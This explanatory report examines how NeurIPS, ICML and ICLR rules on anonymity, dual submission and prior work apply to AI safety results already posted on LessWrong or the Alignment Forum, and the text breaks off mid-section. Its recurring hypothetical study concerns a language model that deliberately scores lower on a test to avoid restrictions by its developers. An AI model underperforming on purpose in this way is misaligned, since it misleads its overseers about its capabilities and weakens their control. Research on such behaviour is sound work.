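# Double-blind review rules and AI safety results already posted on public forums

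## What are double-blind review and dual submission, and where do forum posts come in?

Double-blind review is peer review in which reviewers do not learn who wrote a paper and authors do not learn who reviewed it. Three leading machine learning conferences use it: NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). All three also forbid dual submission, which means submitting work that another archival venue has published or accepted, or is still reviewing. A venue is archival if its accepted papers enter a permanent published record and count as publications.

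Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, often post a result on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum or a blog before submitting it to these conferences as a paper. The posts frequently carry their names, so a reviewer who receives the anonymous paper may be able to find a signed version with a short web search.

### One conference cycle

NeurIPS 2026, for example, set deadlines of 4 May for abstracts and 6 May for full papers. Authors upload both to OpenReview, the website where all three conferences run submission and review. The PDF doesn't include their names, but they enter them in the submission form. The organisers use OpenReview profiles to keep a paper away from the authors' colleagues and recent co-authors.

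Reviewers browse the early abstracts and bid on the papers they would like to review, which is why ICLR deletes placeholder abstracts. A reviewer who has already read a forum post about a paper's result could recognise it from the abstract, before seeing the paper.

Most reviewers are also authors. ICML requires each submission to have at least one author who serves as a reviewer, unless none is qualified or available. It asks that reviewers have research experience equivalent to that of a second-year graduate student and at least two peer-reviewed papers as a primary author. Each reviewer takes five or six submissions, and ICML aims for three reviews per paper. An area chair, who is a more senior researcher, checks the quality of the reviews, leads the discussion and recommends a decision. At NeurIPS, a senior area chair oversees about ten area chairs, and the program chairs run the whole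 process.

NeurIPS reviewers had from 29 May to 25 June to write their reports. They scored each paper on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and gave it an overall mark from 1 to 6. Authors saw the reviews on 22 July and could answer each one in up to 10,000 characters, but could not change the paper. Authors, reviewers and area chairs then had a week of discussion from 27 July, and the reviewers and area chairs continued for another week without the authors. Authors received decisions on 24 September, 141 days after submission and more than two months before the conference. ICLR moves faster. For its 2027 conference, it set a paper deadline of 25 September 2026 and a decision date of 16 December, just under twelve weeks later.

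The conferences differ in what they make public. NeurIPS publishes accepted papers with their reviews, and lets authors choose whether to do the same for rejected papers. ICML has a similar arrangement, and also releases the originally submitted manuscript. ICLR makes much more public. It posts the reviews publicly as soon as it releases them, lets any logged-in user comment under their own name, and after the decisions adds the authors' names to every submission, including the rejected ones. An author who withdraws a paper after the deadline loses anonymity immediately.

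### Why an accepted paper matters

NeurIPS and ICLR turn down or lose to withdrawal most of the papers submitted to them. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the main track received 21,575 valid submissions that year and accepted 5,290, or 24.52%. ICLR (2026) reported 19,525 valid submissions and 5,355 acceptances, or 27.4%. The ICLR total includes 5,042 papers that authors withdrew and 779 that the organisers desk rejected, meaning they rejected them for breaking a rule or for their content without fully judging their scientific merit. ICLR accepted about 39% of the remaining papers.

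Authors whose papers are accepted gain both attention and a credential. In explaining the submission policies for 2027, the ICLR chairs said peer review is meant to pick out the findings that deserve wide notice in a field too large for anyone to read, and to push authors to make their work more robust. It is also meant to signal credibility to people who cannot assess the research themselves, and to help institutions decide who gets jobs, tenure, grants and computing resources. The chairs conceded that the impact of research often becomes clear only years later. Hiring committees and funders cannot wait that long, so they use publication as an intermediate signal.

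One accepted paper at any conference or journal on ICLR's list also qualifies an author to review for ICLR. For 2027, each author may appear on only one submission where no author has such a paper. This limit applies to a group of researchers who have published only on forums, even if other safety researchers know their work well.

### Why the conferences hide names and forbid duplicates

ICML says double-blind review is meant to reduce the biases that might arise when a reviewer knows who wrote a submission. A reviewer might, for example, excuse a gap in a famous laboratory's paper but reject an unknown student's paper for the same gap. ICML tells reviewers not to search for the papers assigned to them, but admits that it cannot enforce this and that some reviewers will have legitimately come across a version that names its authors.

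Hiding the reviewers' names serves a different purpose, protecting them from pressure. In 2025, while authors and reviewers were discussing submissions to ICLR 2026, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview to collect and release the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the papers. Reports of attempted collusion, threats and harassment followed immediately, and reviewers felt pressure to change their scores. ICLR restored all scores to their pre-discussion values, froze the discussion and assigned new area chairs. The episode is good evidence for protecting reviewers, but much weaker evidence on whether knowing the authors' names distorts a reviewer's judgement, which is the concern when a forum post reveals who wrote a paper.

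The ban on dual submission protects reviewers' time. If ICML and another conference each gave the same manuscript three reviews, six people would do the work of three, and the authors might end up with two publications for one result. Organisers already struggle to find enough qualified reviewers. ICLR found that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. When ICML tightened a related rule for 2026, it said it wanted to discourage "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers with small variations on one theme, because they burden reviewers without necessarily advancing the field.

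The dual-submission rule is meant to prevent duplicate reviewing and duplicate credit, so it depends more on whether a work is archival than on whether the public can read it. ICML's accepted papers are clearly archival because they appear in a numbered, edited volume, most recently PMLR's *Proceedings of the 43rd International Conference on Machine Learning* (2026). A rejected ICLR submission stays online indefinitely with its authors' names and its reviews, but ICLR classes it as non-archival and lets the authors submit it elsewhere.

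### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

LessWrong is a public forum that grew up around the "rationality" community, people interested in how to reason and decide better. It has long been one of the main places online to discuss AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018, is a more selective site for the same subject. The LessWrong team runs both on a shared codebase and database. Users choose their account names, so some work is pseudonymous, but established researchers commonly use their real names. The introductory reading that the Alignment Forum recommends includes its authors' full names and, in most cases, their employers.

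Anyone can post on LessWrong. The Alignment Forum restricts direct posting to members, of whom there were about 50 to 100 in 2021, according to the FAQ its administrators wrote that year, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* Members can post without review and can promote other people's posts and comments from LessWrong. A non-member's submission joins a queue and gets a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation if it is rejected. Meanwhile, the post goes up on LessWrong, where everyone can read and discuss it immediately, and it stays there whatever the decision. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, so a researcher cannot limit who sees a result by posting it on the Alignment Forum.

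The selection of members has caused some friction. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a 2021 LessWrong post, a PhD student in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models) described applying for membership three times without a reply. The student had co-written a long review of the field's papers but could not answer comments on the Alignment Forum's copy of it. A site administrator apologised, blamed a bug for the commenting problem, and explained that a member is closer to a curator than to an author, since most people with posts on the Alignment Forum are not members. The administrator added that, before the launch, researchers had said almost unanimously that they would not take part in an open forum because discussion on most of them was so poor. The student was not wholly persuaded and said that getting a safety paper into an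 AI conference had in some ways been easier.

Readers vote and comment on a post if they wish, and a member or administrator decides whether it belongs on the selective site. The administrators called what their readers do "peer review", in quotation marks, but it is not peer review in the conferences' sense because no one assigns reviewers to a post or has to check its claims. This report therefore classes forum posts as not peer reviewed, whichever of the two sites they appear on.

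Safety researchers still have several reasons to publish on forums, and the most obvious is speed. A post is public within minutes, while a NeurIPS author waits twenty weeks for a decision and, if rejected, may have to start again elsewhere. The administrators of the AI Alignment Forum argued that conferences and journals might once have been the best way to improve discussion, but that a well-designed forum now offered more to a young field without settled methods. They cited immediate publication, ratings from many readers, easy linking, and a single place where newcomers can catch up. They were arguing for their own site, but by then several hundred researchers had contributed roughly two thousand posts and nine thousand comments in about three years.

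The forums also accept work at a much earlier stage. The administrators' rule of thumb is to welcome any thought worth raising with a colleague in the lab. A post may therefore be anything from a rough idea that shares little with the eventual paper to a write-up of every experiment in the paper.

Some people in the field are uncomfortable with the venue. The student who complained about membership did not want the review to appear only on LessWrong, which academic colleagues would take for a forum about rationality. A post and a conference paper therefore serve different purposes for researchers with an academic audience, and many will want both.

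### Three separate questions

Conference rules matter for a forum post when its authors also want to publish the work at a conference. Authors worry that the post will get their paper rejected. That worry involves three separate questions, each with its own rule.

- **Does the post reveal who wrote the paper?** The anonymity rules cover this. They bear mainly on the submitted files and on what reviewers may go looking for. ICML, for instance, rejects a paper that gives away its authors, but does not treat it as a breach if outside material would allow a reviewer to work out who they are.
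- **Does the post count as an earlier publication of the same work?** This falls under the dual-submission rules, and the authors' names have no bearing on it.
- **Does the post make the paper look less new?** Here the rules on prior and contemporaneous work apply. Contemporaneous work is work by others that appeared so close to the deadline that reviewers may not reject a submission by comparison with it. ICML calls it "concurrent" research and deals with it in a separate document, ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*.

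Anonymity, dual submission and novelty are separate questions, and a paper can raise one without the others. If a researcher posts a result under a pseudonym, a reviewer who finds the post doesn't learn the researcher's name but can see that the result has been public for months. Authors who resubmit a paper that another conference has already accepted break the dual-submission rule even if they remove every trace of their identity. If a stranger posts the same result first, the post reveals nothing about the authors and doesn't count as their publication, so only the question of novelty remains.

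Different people also decide these matters. A paper can be desk-rejected for breaching anonymity or for dual submission, whatever its merit. Reviewers and the area chair judge novelty, which is part of that merit. In difficult cases, NeurIPS lets the area chair determine when an earlier piece of work was published.

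## May authors post under their own names before or during review?

All three conferences let authors post a version of their work online under their own names before the deadline or during review, and doing so will not by itself get the paper rejected. The conferences do restrict what authors put in the files they submit, and NeurIPS and ICML also restrict how authors publicise the work before the decision.

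### What authors must leave out of the paper

All three conferences require anonymous submissions. NeurIPS extends the requirement to supplementary material, code and anything the paper links to, and asks authors to leave out acknowledgements. ICML also prohibits grant numbers and links to public code repositories, and rejects papers that reveal their authors, even implicitly. A link that shows a GitHub username can be enough for desk rejection. ICLR desk rejects any paper whose main text or supplementary material reveals who wrote it.

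A researcher who turns a forum post into a paper can easily break these rules by accident. The post may thank its commenters, name a funder, link to the project's code or refer to "our previous post". These details are harmless on LessWrong, but the researcher has to remove them from the submission.

The conferences ask authors to cite their own earlier work in the third person, so Smith would write "Smith and colleagues showed" instead of "we showed". This works well if the earlier work is different research. But if a forum post reports the same result as the paper, a third-person citation either makes the paper look like a copy or reveals to the reviewer that Smith wrote both.

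The conferences avoid this problem by letting authors leave the signed version unmentioned. NeurIPS allows them to submit work that is already public as a preprint without citing the preprint. ICLR allows a nearly identical version on arXiv, the main preprint server in the field, as long as the submitted paper does not refer to it explicitly. ICML is the strictest and forbids any reference in the submitted paper to a signed version that authors have posted or plan to post before the decision.

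Partial overlap is harder. Suppose a post from last spring reported two of the five experiments in the paper. It could be an early version of the paper, which the authors should not mention, or separate work, which they should cite in the third person. None of the three conferences explains how to tell these apart. ICML tells authors to cite their previously published papers where the overlap is substantial and to explain the differences, but it is unclear whether an informal post counts as a published paper. Either way, the authors should not describe the post as their own.

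Authors must also stay anonymous when they answer their reviews. NeurIPS bars links in these responses, except that authors may send the area chair an anonymous link to code if the reviewers asked for it. ICML bars links that identify the authors, links to personal websites, and shortened links, which could record a reviewer's internet address. If a reviewer objects that someone on LessWrong has already shown the result, the author cannot reply that the post is theirs, but they can ask the area chair how to handle the objection without giving a name.

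### What authors may post, and how they may promote it

NeurIPS gives the most explicit permission. It accepts signed preprints on arXiv and other online repositories, personal websites and social media. Authors who use the NeurIPS template for the public version must choose its "preprint" setting, and the public version should not include a line such as "Under review at NeurIPS".

A signed preprint alone does not violate double-blind review at NeurIPS, but "aggressive advertising" of a paper under submission may. NeurIPS doesn't define the phrase or give examples. It says its rules are meant to let authors establish a public date for their work and share it promptly while protecting the review process. Announcing a paper once is well within that purpose. Repeated promotion during the review period is harder to justify, because the work is already public and dated.

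ICML's rule is clearer. Authors may post their work on preprint servers before submission or during review, and may give talks about it, but they may not advertise it as an ICML submission between submitting the paper and receiving the decision. For 2026, that period was about thirteen weeks, from the paper deadline on 28 January to the scheduled notification date of 30 April.

Authors may publicise a result but not where they submitted it, probably because the conference's name helps a reviewer match a public post to an anonymous paper. A reviewer who comes across a post about deceptive behaviour in language models may not connect it with any of the five or six papers assigned to them. If the post also mentions that the work is under review at ICML, the reviewer can make the connection much more easily.

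ICLR has no promotion rule in its call for papers or the policies in its author guidelines. Its review process is also more open, so there is less to conceal about where a paper is under review. ICML, by contrast, keeps submissions out of public view during review. OpenReview supplies a reference for citing a paper under review at ICLR, with its title, year and web address but not its authors.

ICLR's public discussion period (5 to 18 November for the 2027 conference) creates a different risk for forum authors. A LessWrong reader who recognised the result could leave a comment linking to the signed post, and the reviewers would learn the authors' names without searching for them.

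The table compares the main rules.

| | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May authors post a signed version? | Yes, on repositories, personal websites and social media | Yes, on preprint servers, before or during review | Yes, on arXiv and similar sites, before or during review |
| May they name the conference in public? | The public version should not mention review at NeurIPS | Not between submission and decision | No rule in the call or the guidelines' policies |
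| May they promote the work in other ways? | Yes, but "aggressive advertising" may be a violation | Yes, including in talks | No rule in the call or the guidelines' policies |
| May the paper mention its signed version? | Authors need not cite it, and no link may identify them | No | Not explicitly |
| What happens if the paper reveals its authors? | Desk rejection | Desk rejection | Desk rejection |
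| Do rejected papers become public? | Only if the authors choose | Only if the authors choose | Yes, with the authors' names |

### How ICML's rules have changed since 2022

ICML used to be more restrictive. Its call for the 2022 conference (ICML, 2021) already let authors post preprints, but during review they could give talks only to "restricted audiences", a term the call did not define. Presumably a seminar inside a laboratory would have qualified and a public talk streamed online would not. ICML also strongly discouraged authors from advertising a preprint on social media or in the press while it was under submission.

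Another passage in the 2022 call was hard to reconcile with the permission to post. ICML listed "actions that reveal the identities of the authors to potential reviewers" among the things that could violate double-blind review. Read literally, that could include anything published under one's own name that a reviewer might see. The next paragraph allowed signed preprints, so ICML cannot have meant it so broadly, but a cautious author could reasonably have been unsure whether a forum post was allowed.

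By 2026, ICML had dropped all three restrictions from its call. Authors could speak to any audience, and ICML no longer discouraged publicity in general. It still banned authors from identifying their work as an ICML submission. In 2022 this ban began when they submitted the abstract, and in 2026 it began when they submitted the paper, which could be several days later.

ICML now treats advertising a paper as under submission to the conference more seriously than it did in 2022. The 2022 call for papers singled out plagiarism and the misuse of privileged information as unethical conduct. The 2026 call lists such advertising as an ethics violation alongside plagiarism, collusion and prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a paper to manipulate an AI system that may help review it. However, ICML restricts less publicity overall than it did in 2022. A researcher who knows only the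 2022 rules would therefore be too cautious about talks and social media, and might underestimate the risk of naming the conference.

The rules may change again for 2027. *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, by the program chairs and communication chair (Huang, Mairal and colleagues), announces the release of the new call for papers. Authors who plan to submit need to check that call rather than rely on the 2026 wording. ICML has set the paper deadline for 22 January 2027 and final decisions for 3 May, so a ban with the same start and end points would last a little over fourteen weeks.

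### Do these rules cover forum posts?

None of the three conferences mentions LessWrong or the Alignment Forum in these rules, so authors have to work out how wording meant mainly for preprints applies to forum posts. The answer is fairly clear, though the reasoning differs between conferences.

The case for letting authors post under their own names is strongest at NeurIPS. NeurIPS names personal websites directly, and a researcher's own blog is one. LessWrong fits reasonably well under social media, since it has user accounts, voting and comment threads. Many posts are looser than a preprint, which is a public version of the paper itself. Even if the NeurIPS rule is read as covering only preprints, it would make little sense to allow the complete paper online with its authors' names on it but reject authors for posting an informal account that contains less.

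ICML's permission is narrower, because it refers to "preprint servers such as arXiv", and a forum is not a preprint server. But other ICML rules imply that forum posts are allowed too. ICML tolerates outside material, including technical reports published on the internet or elsewhere, even if it identifies the authors. Its ban on referring to a signed version covers versions posted anywhere online, which suggests that ICML expects authors to post outside preprint servers too. ICML also forbids authors to advertise work on social media as an ICML submission, which would be unnecessary if they could not discuss the work there at all.

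ICLR's anonymity rules mention only arXiv, but its dual-submission policy accepts papers that have appeared on "non-peer reviewed websites (like arXiv)", which include forums. That wording concerns earlier publication, not anonymity, but ICLR refers to the dual-submission policy in its paragraph on double-blind review, when it explains that authors may have papers on arXiv. It would be strange for ICLR to penalize a forum post under its anonymity rules when its dual-submission policy allows the post.

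Posting on a forum differs from uploading to a preprint server because it also publicises the work. A conference can let authors upload a paper to arXiv while limiting how they announce it on social media, but a LessWrong post reaches the forum's readers as soon as it appears. Of the three conferences, this might matter only at NeurIPS, because of its caveat about advertising. That caveat is about what authors do to promote a paper, so it would be a stretch to apply it to a single post that became popular because readers liked it.

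An author with an unusual case can also ask in advance. ICLR gives an address for its program chairs in its call for papers, and ICML has a contact form for questions its published answers do not cover.

### What reviewers may do

The conferences allow signed versions to exist, so they depend on reviewers not to look for them. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to try to find out who wrote the papers assigned to them, for example by searching arXiv, and calls doing so an "active violation" of its policy. A reviewer who comes across a signed version by chance has done nothing wrong and can keep the paper, because NeurIPS doesn't regard this as a conflict of interest.

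ICML, which has a similar ban, also asks reviewers to read each paper at least once before searching for related research. Reviewers have to know the related literature to judge whether a result is new, and searching for it may well turn up the authors' own post. Reading the paper first at least gives reviewers a chance to form an opinion before seeing a name.

ICLR's author guidelines cover a similar case, in which authors report their ranking in a public competition and a reviewer could identify them from the leaderboard. ICLR lets authors name the competition and their ranking, and advises reviewers not to look them up on the leaderboard.

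The reviewers best qualified to judge a safety paper are likely to include regular forum readers, who may have read the post months earlier. Reading it then was a chance encounter, but going back to a half-remembered post to check who wrote it is an attempt to identify the authors, which NeurIPS forbids.

Reviewers who already know who wrote a paper should also avoid telling the other reviewers. NeurIPS asks reviewers who have seen a workshop version of a paper not to mention it in the review, to maintain anonymity. The same reasoning applies to a forum post, since a reviewer who cites the signed post as the paper's source reveals the authors to the rest of the panel.

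### What the penalties are

Authors who reveal their identity in the submitted files face desk rejection at all three conferences. The penalties for promotion are less definite. NeurIPS may treat aggressive advertising as a violation of double-blind review, but it specifies no penalty for that or for a public version that mentions NeurIPS.

ICML has the most detailed system of penalties. It lists breaches of anonymity, formatting errors and excess length as grounds for rejecting the individual paper. For other offences, such as prompt injection, neglecting reviewing duties or trying to identify reviewers, it may reject every paper by the same author.

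Advertising a paper as an ICML submission is on neither list, but both lists are explicitly incomplete, and violating the call for papers can lead to either penalty. The program chairs, the integrity chair or ICML's oversight committee would investigate, and could reject the author's submissions or impose other sanctions. ICML also records the names of people who violate its ethics standards and may share them with other conferences, journals or organisations that ask. A careless sentence in a forum post could therefore have consequences beyond one paper, although ICML has considerable discretion and need not apply its heaviest penalty.

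The rules on identity are stricter for authors than for reviewers. An author who tries to identify a reviewer at ICML risks losing every submission. Reviewers are also barred from searching for authors, but ICML cannot enforce its ban, and NeurIPS sets no specific penalty for breaking its own. Authors who post under their own names should assume that at least some reviewers will identify them, by accident or on purpose.

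### When ICLR releases the authors' names

At ICLR, anonymity ends with the decision, even for papers that are not accepted. If as many papers miss acceptance for 2027 as for 2026, about 14,000 will stay online with their authors' names.

ICLR reveals authors' names as soon as they withdraw a paper, unless they withdraw before the submission deadline, in which case ICLR deletes the paper. Authors who withdraw after poor reviews in November to try another conference are therefore named several weeks earlier than if they had waited for a rejection. In its call, ICLR reminds first-time submitters of this lasting public record and advises them to keep working if they are not certain that everything in the paper is correct.

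If ICLR rejects a paper in December and the authors send it to ICML in January, a copy with their names on it is already on OpenReview with its reviews. ICML's reviewers could find that copy as easily as a LessWrong post, so keeping the result off the forums does less to protect anonymity. Neither the OpenReview copy nor a forum post breaches ICML's anonymity rules as long as the new submission does not refer to it.

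NeurIPS and ICML, by contrast, publish a rejected paper only if its authors choose. NeurIPS gives them two weeks after the notification deadline to opt in. A researcher is therefore more likely to stay anonymous through several rounds of submission at these two conferences, provided no signed version appears elsewhere.

### Four posts tested against the rules

Suppose a researcher finds that a language model scores lower on a test when given signs that a high score will lead its developers to restrict it. She writes up the experiment on LessWrong under her full name and submits an anonymous paper about it.

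In the simplest case, the post describes the result, links to the code and does not mention a conference. All three conferences allow this, whether she publishes it a month before the deadline or a month after. The post can have the same title and figures as the paper, since none of the conferences requires authors to disguise the connection, though a different title would make reviewers less likely to find the post by accident.

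Now suppose she adds "submitted to ICML" to the post while the paper is under review there. This breaks ICML's rule, even though the rest of the post is acceptable. Writing the same words in a reply to a commenter would be just as risky, because ICML allows no exceptions during the review period. If she wrote them in the post before submitting, she should delete them when she submits, since the post will still be online during review. She can name the conference once she has the decision.

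Writing "under review at NeurIPS" on a public version of a paper goes against the conference's instructions, though the consequences are less clear. Neither ICLR's call for papers nor the policies in its author guidelines rule out "submitted to ICLR". Any reviewer who saw that line in a post would still learn that the author had a paper in the current round, so the author gains little by including it.

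The three conferences differ most on social media campaigns. If a researcher and her co-authors posted about their result every day for three weeks during the review period, asked well-known researchers to share it and gave interviews about it, NeurIPS could well call this aggressive advertising, although she couldn't know the limit in advance. ICML allows such a campaign in 2026 if nobody involved presents the work as an ICML submission, but would have strongly discouraged it in 2022. ICLR has no rule against it in its call for papers or the policies in its author guidelines. One short announcement with a link to the forum post would be safe at all three if it didn't name the conference.

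In the last case, the paper itself links to her signed LessWrong post, perhaps to give reviewers a longer account of the experiment. She then risks desk rejection at all three conferences, because NeurIPS applies its anonymity rule to linked material, ICML forbids any reference to the signed version, and ICLR rejects papers that reveal their authors. Moving the link to a footnote, an appendix or the code instructions would not help. If reviewers need the longer account, she can remove the identifying details and put it in the appendix, where all three conferences accept additional material.

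## Does a forum post count as earlier publication or prior work?

NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML do not treat a forum post as an earlier publication, so authors may post a result on a forum and then submit it. Someone else's post can still count against a paper's novelty at NeurIPS and ICML if it appeared early enough, but ICLR told its 2026 reviewers not to reject a paper for omitting a comparison with work not published in a peer-reviewed venue.

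### Why a post is not a dual submission

NeurIPS limits its rule to "any other archival submission by an overlapping set of authors". A forum post is not archival, so the rule does not cover it. ICLR bans papers identical or substantially similar to published versions but exempts work that has appeared on websites without peer review, so a paper could match an earlier forum post word for word and still be allowed.

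ICML's wording leaves slightly more room for doubt. ICML bars papers that are substantially similar to versions the authors have "previously published", had accepted, or submitted in parallel to other conferences or journals, and in everyday speech a blog post counts as published. ICML must mean something narrower, because it lets authors put the whole paper on arXiv, which is just as public. ICML's answers to authors' questions about dual submission cover only papers that another conference has accepted or is still reviewing.

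All three conferences also exempt work presented at workshops that publish no proceedings. A safety researcher can post a result on a forum, present it at such a workshop and then submit it to the main conference without breaking any of these rules.

Authors are more likely to break dual-submission rules by moving a paper between conferences than by posting it on a forum. NeurIPS forbids authors to send a paper to another archival venue while NeurIPS is reviewing it, and may desk reject the paper at any stage. NeurIPS authors received their decisions on 24 September 2026, one day before ICLR's paper deadline but six days after its abstract deadline. Anyone who registered an abstract at ICLR in case NeurIPS rejected the paper therefore did so while NeurIPS still had it under review. ICML explicitly applies its rule at the full-paper deadline, so authors can register an abstract and withdraw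 it if the other conference accepts the paper. The NeurIPS handbook has no similar allowance, and a cautious author would ask the program chairs first.

### Splitting one project into several papers

Forums accept small, early pieces of work, so one project may produce five posts in five months. Turning each post into a separate conference paper would conflict with ICML's policy on "thinly sliced contributions".

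Under that policy, ICML treats papers submitted to the same year's conference as prior work for one another if their author lists overlap. If the papers are on related topics, the authors must cite the other papers in each one, discuss them in its main text, and upload anonymous copies of them. ICML considers two papers related if a reader skimming them side by side would wonder how they differ or how much one adds to the other.

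Even if authors disclose the overlap, ICML may still reject a paper that looks too incremental beside a related one. Concealing the overlap is much riskier, because ICML may desk reject everything the same authors have submitted, even if the offending paper differs substantively from the ones it fails to cite. ICML's program chairs warned the heads of research groups that they could have all their submissions rejected because of a co-author's abuse that they knew nothing about.

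NeurIPS also objects to authors who submit two or more very similar papers hoping that one will be accepted, and may reject them all. ICLR (2025) said it knew of possible cases of authors submitting several slightly different papers, and discussed these as violations of its dual-submission policy.

These rules cover papers that authors submit to conferences, so a team with five forum posts and one paper has made one submission, however little each post contained.

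### When other people's work counts as prior work

Two teams can easily reach the same result within weeks of each other, so the conferences protect authors from comparisons with contemporaneous work, though each conference defines "contemporaneous" differently.

NeurIPS set its 2026 cutoff for prior work at 1 March, 66 days before the paper deadline. Reviewers should generally not reject a submission by comparing it with a paper that appeared online after that date, whether on arXiv or at a conference. Authors should still cite and discuss later work, and compare their results with it where feasible. Any paper that influenced the submission counts as prior work, whatever its date.

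ICML does not require authors to discuss work that became public less than two months before the full-paper deadline, though it welcomes such discussion. The 2026 deadline was 28 January, so the cutoff was 28 November 2025. But if the recent work shares an author with the submission, ICML treats it as prior work, unless it is a preprint of the submission itself.

ICLR's rule for 2026 was the most generous. Its two-month window also ran up to the paper deadline, from 24 July to 24 September 2025, but ICLR counted only papers published at peer-reviewed venues. Authors did not have to compare their work with a paper that existed only on arXiv, even if that paper was years old. ICLR strongly encouraged them to cite any such papers they knew of, and reviewers could point them out, but a missing comparison could not be a reason for rejection. The current round follows the 2027 reviewer guide, which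 ICLR posted on 28 July 2026. If ICLR kept the two-month window, the new cutoff would be 25 July 2026.

### Is a forum post a "paper"?

The NeurIPS rule refers to "papers that appeared online". Forum posts appear online, but many are not papers in any ordinary sense.

There is a good argument for counting at least some forum posts as prior work. NeurIPS gives an arXiv paper the same standing as a conference paper, so it does not reserve priority for work that has passed peer review. A post that sets out a method, an experiment and its results gives readers much the same information as an arXiv paper, and it would be odd if a researcher could claim the same discovery as new because the first report was not formatted as a paper. However, while authors can reasonably search arXiv and conference proceedings, they cannot be sure of finding every relevant blog. Many posts also contain only a conjecture.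 If someone suggests on LessWrong that a model might hide an ability, the first experiment to show a model doing so is still new.

The content of the post should therefore matter more than where it appeared. NeurIPS has no explicit test for this and leaves the more nuanced judgements to the area chair. A forum post can be hard to date because its author can revise it. If an author published a post on 20 February and added the decisive experiment on 10 March, the area chair would have to decide which date applied to the result.

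ICML's wording, "works that have been made public", is broader and easily includes forum posts. But ICML also tells reviewers to use good judgement about whether authors should have discussed a paper that has not been peer reviewed, following the best practices of the subfield and asking the area chair for help if necessary. Reviewers could hardly fault authors for missing a post in a subfield where nobody publishes on forums. They could fairly expect AI safety authors to know a widely read Alignment Forum post on their exact subject, though perhaps not a newcomer's post on a personal blog.

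ICLR's 2026 rule does not require authors to compare their work with a forum post, even if the post counts as a paper, because it has not been published at a peer-reviewed venue.

### A rival's post before and after the cutoff

This example returns to the researcher whose language model scores lower on a test when a high score seems likely to bring restrictions. This time, a stranger posts the same experiment on LessWrong, and she doesn't see the post before she submits her paper. The table shows how the post's date would affect her paper under the ICLR 2026 rule.

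| Conference and paper deadline | Rival posts before the cutoff | Rival posts after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 6 May 2026 | 20 February 2026: prior work, if the area chair accepts that the post is a paper | 10 March 2026: contemporaneous, so not a reason to reject, but she should cite it if she learns of it |
| ICML, 28 January 2026 | 20 November 2025: possibly prior work, depending on practice in the subfield | 10 December 2025: concurrent, so she need not discuss it |
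| ICLR, 24 September 2025 | 10 July 2025: no comparison required | 10 August 2025: no comparison required |

Her paper may still be accepted even if the rival's post counts as prior work, because she may have tested more models or ruled out an explanation that the rival left open. She has a serious problem only if the post already contains everything of value in her paper. ICML tells reviewers who notice a missing reference to ask whether including it would change the paper's conclusions, and says authors can easily fix some omissions. NeurIPS tells reviewers who dispute a paper's novelty to supply references, so a reviewer would have to identify the post instead of asserting that the result was familiar.

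ICLR's answer would change if the rival had also published the experiment at a peer-reviewed conference on 10 July 2025. Because that date is before the cutoff, reviewers could expect her to compare her results with the conference paper, though the earlier forum post would still be irrelevant.

The example also depends on her not having seen the post. If she had read it on 10 March and redesigned her experiment in response, NeurIPS would regard it as prior work despite its date, assuming it counts as a paper, and she would have to cite it. ICML similarly requires authors to cite publications that significantly influenced their work. Researchers who read the forums every day will often find it hard to rule out that a prominent post influenced them, so citing it is safer. The anonymity rules don't discourage this, since citing a stranger's post doesn't reveal who wrote the paper.

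### Citing one's own posts

Authors have to treat their own posts about earlier, related research differently from posts that are public versions of the submitted paper.

Authors should cite their own related research in the third person. ICLR gives the example of authors who have put paper A on arXiv and are now submitting a follow-up, paper B. A forum post about last year's project is much like paper A.

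Authors should normally not mention a public version of the same paper. ICML bars any reference to it, ICLR bars explicit references, and NeurIPS lets authors choose.

If a post falls between these two cases, authors can ask what would remain of the paper without the results in the post. If a substantial contribution would remain, the post is earlier work and they should cite it. If almost nothing would remain, the post is an early version of the paper.

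When authors need to cite a related paper of their own that is not public, NeurIPS tells them to include an anonymous copy with the submission and attribute it to "Anonymous et al." This protects anonymity because no signed version is public. It would be pointless for a forum post, since anyone could find the original by searching for a sentence from the anonymous copy.

### Three interim posts and one combined paper

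Suppose a team studies whether training a model to be honest in one language also makes it honest in others. The team posts its results for French on 1 October 2025, for Hindi on 5 December and for Swahili on 10 January 2026. On 28 January it submits one paper to ICML that combines all three experiments and adds a short analysis.

The team hasn't broken the dual-submission rule, because it didn't submit any of the posts to a conference or journal. It also hasn't sliced its work thinly in ICML's sense, because it has submitted only one paper.

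The Hindi and Swahili posts appeared after the 28 November cutoff, but the team cannot call them concurrent research because it wrote them. On a strict reading of novelty, all three posts are prior work, and the paper's only new contribution is the short analysis. A reviewer who took that view could reasonably recommend rejection.

The strict reading is hard to defend, however. ICML makes an exception for a preprint of the submission, so the team could have posted the whole paper on 10 January without harming its novelty. Penalising the team for releasing the same material in three parts would make no sense. The posts are better understood as partial early versions of the paper, so the team should not refer to them in the submission. ICML has not addressed this case, though, and a team that wanted certainty would have to ask the program chairs.

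The same team could make a similar argument at NeurIPS. The posts are not archival submissions, and NeurIPS accepts work that is already public as a preprint. ICLR is the safest of the three, because its exemption for websites without peer review applies to each post separately.

The answer changes if the team submits its interim results as papers. If it sent the French, Hindi and Swahili experiments to ICML as three submissions, each would count as prior work for the other two and would have to discuss them. If a conference had already accepted a paper on the French experiment, the combined paper would need enough new material not to be substantially similar to it.

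Reusing a post can also raise an authorship problem. Suppose a fifth person ran the Hindi experiment and co-wrote the post about it but has since left the project. ICML requires the author list to include everyone who made a significant contribution, and the listed authors must have written the whole text. The team therefore cannot copy the Hindi post into its paper and leave the fifth person out. It must settle the author list by the abstract deadline, which was 23 January for ICML 2026.

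### When a reviewer finds matching text

An author who follows the advice to leave a post unmentioned may look like a plagiarist. A reviewer searching for related work may find a LessWrong post with the same figures and several identical paragraphs, written by someone the paper doesn't cite. Because the reviewer cannot see who wrote the paper, they cannot tell whether the author reused her own work or copied someone else's.

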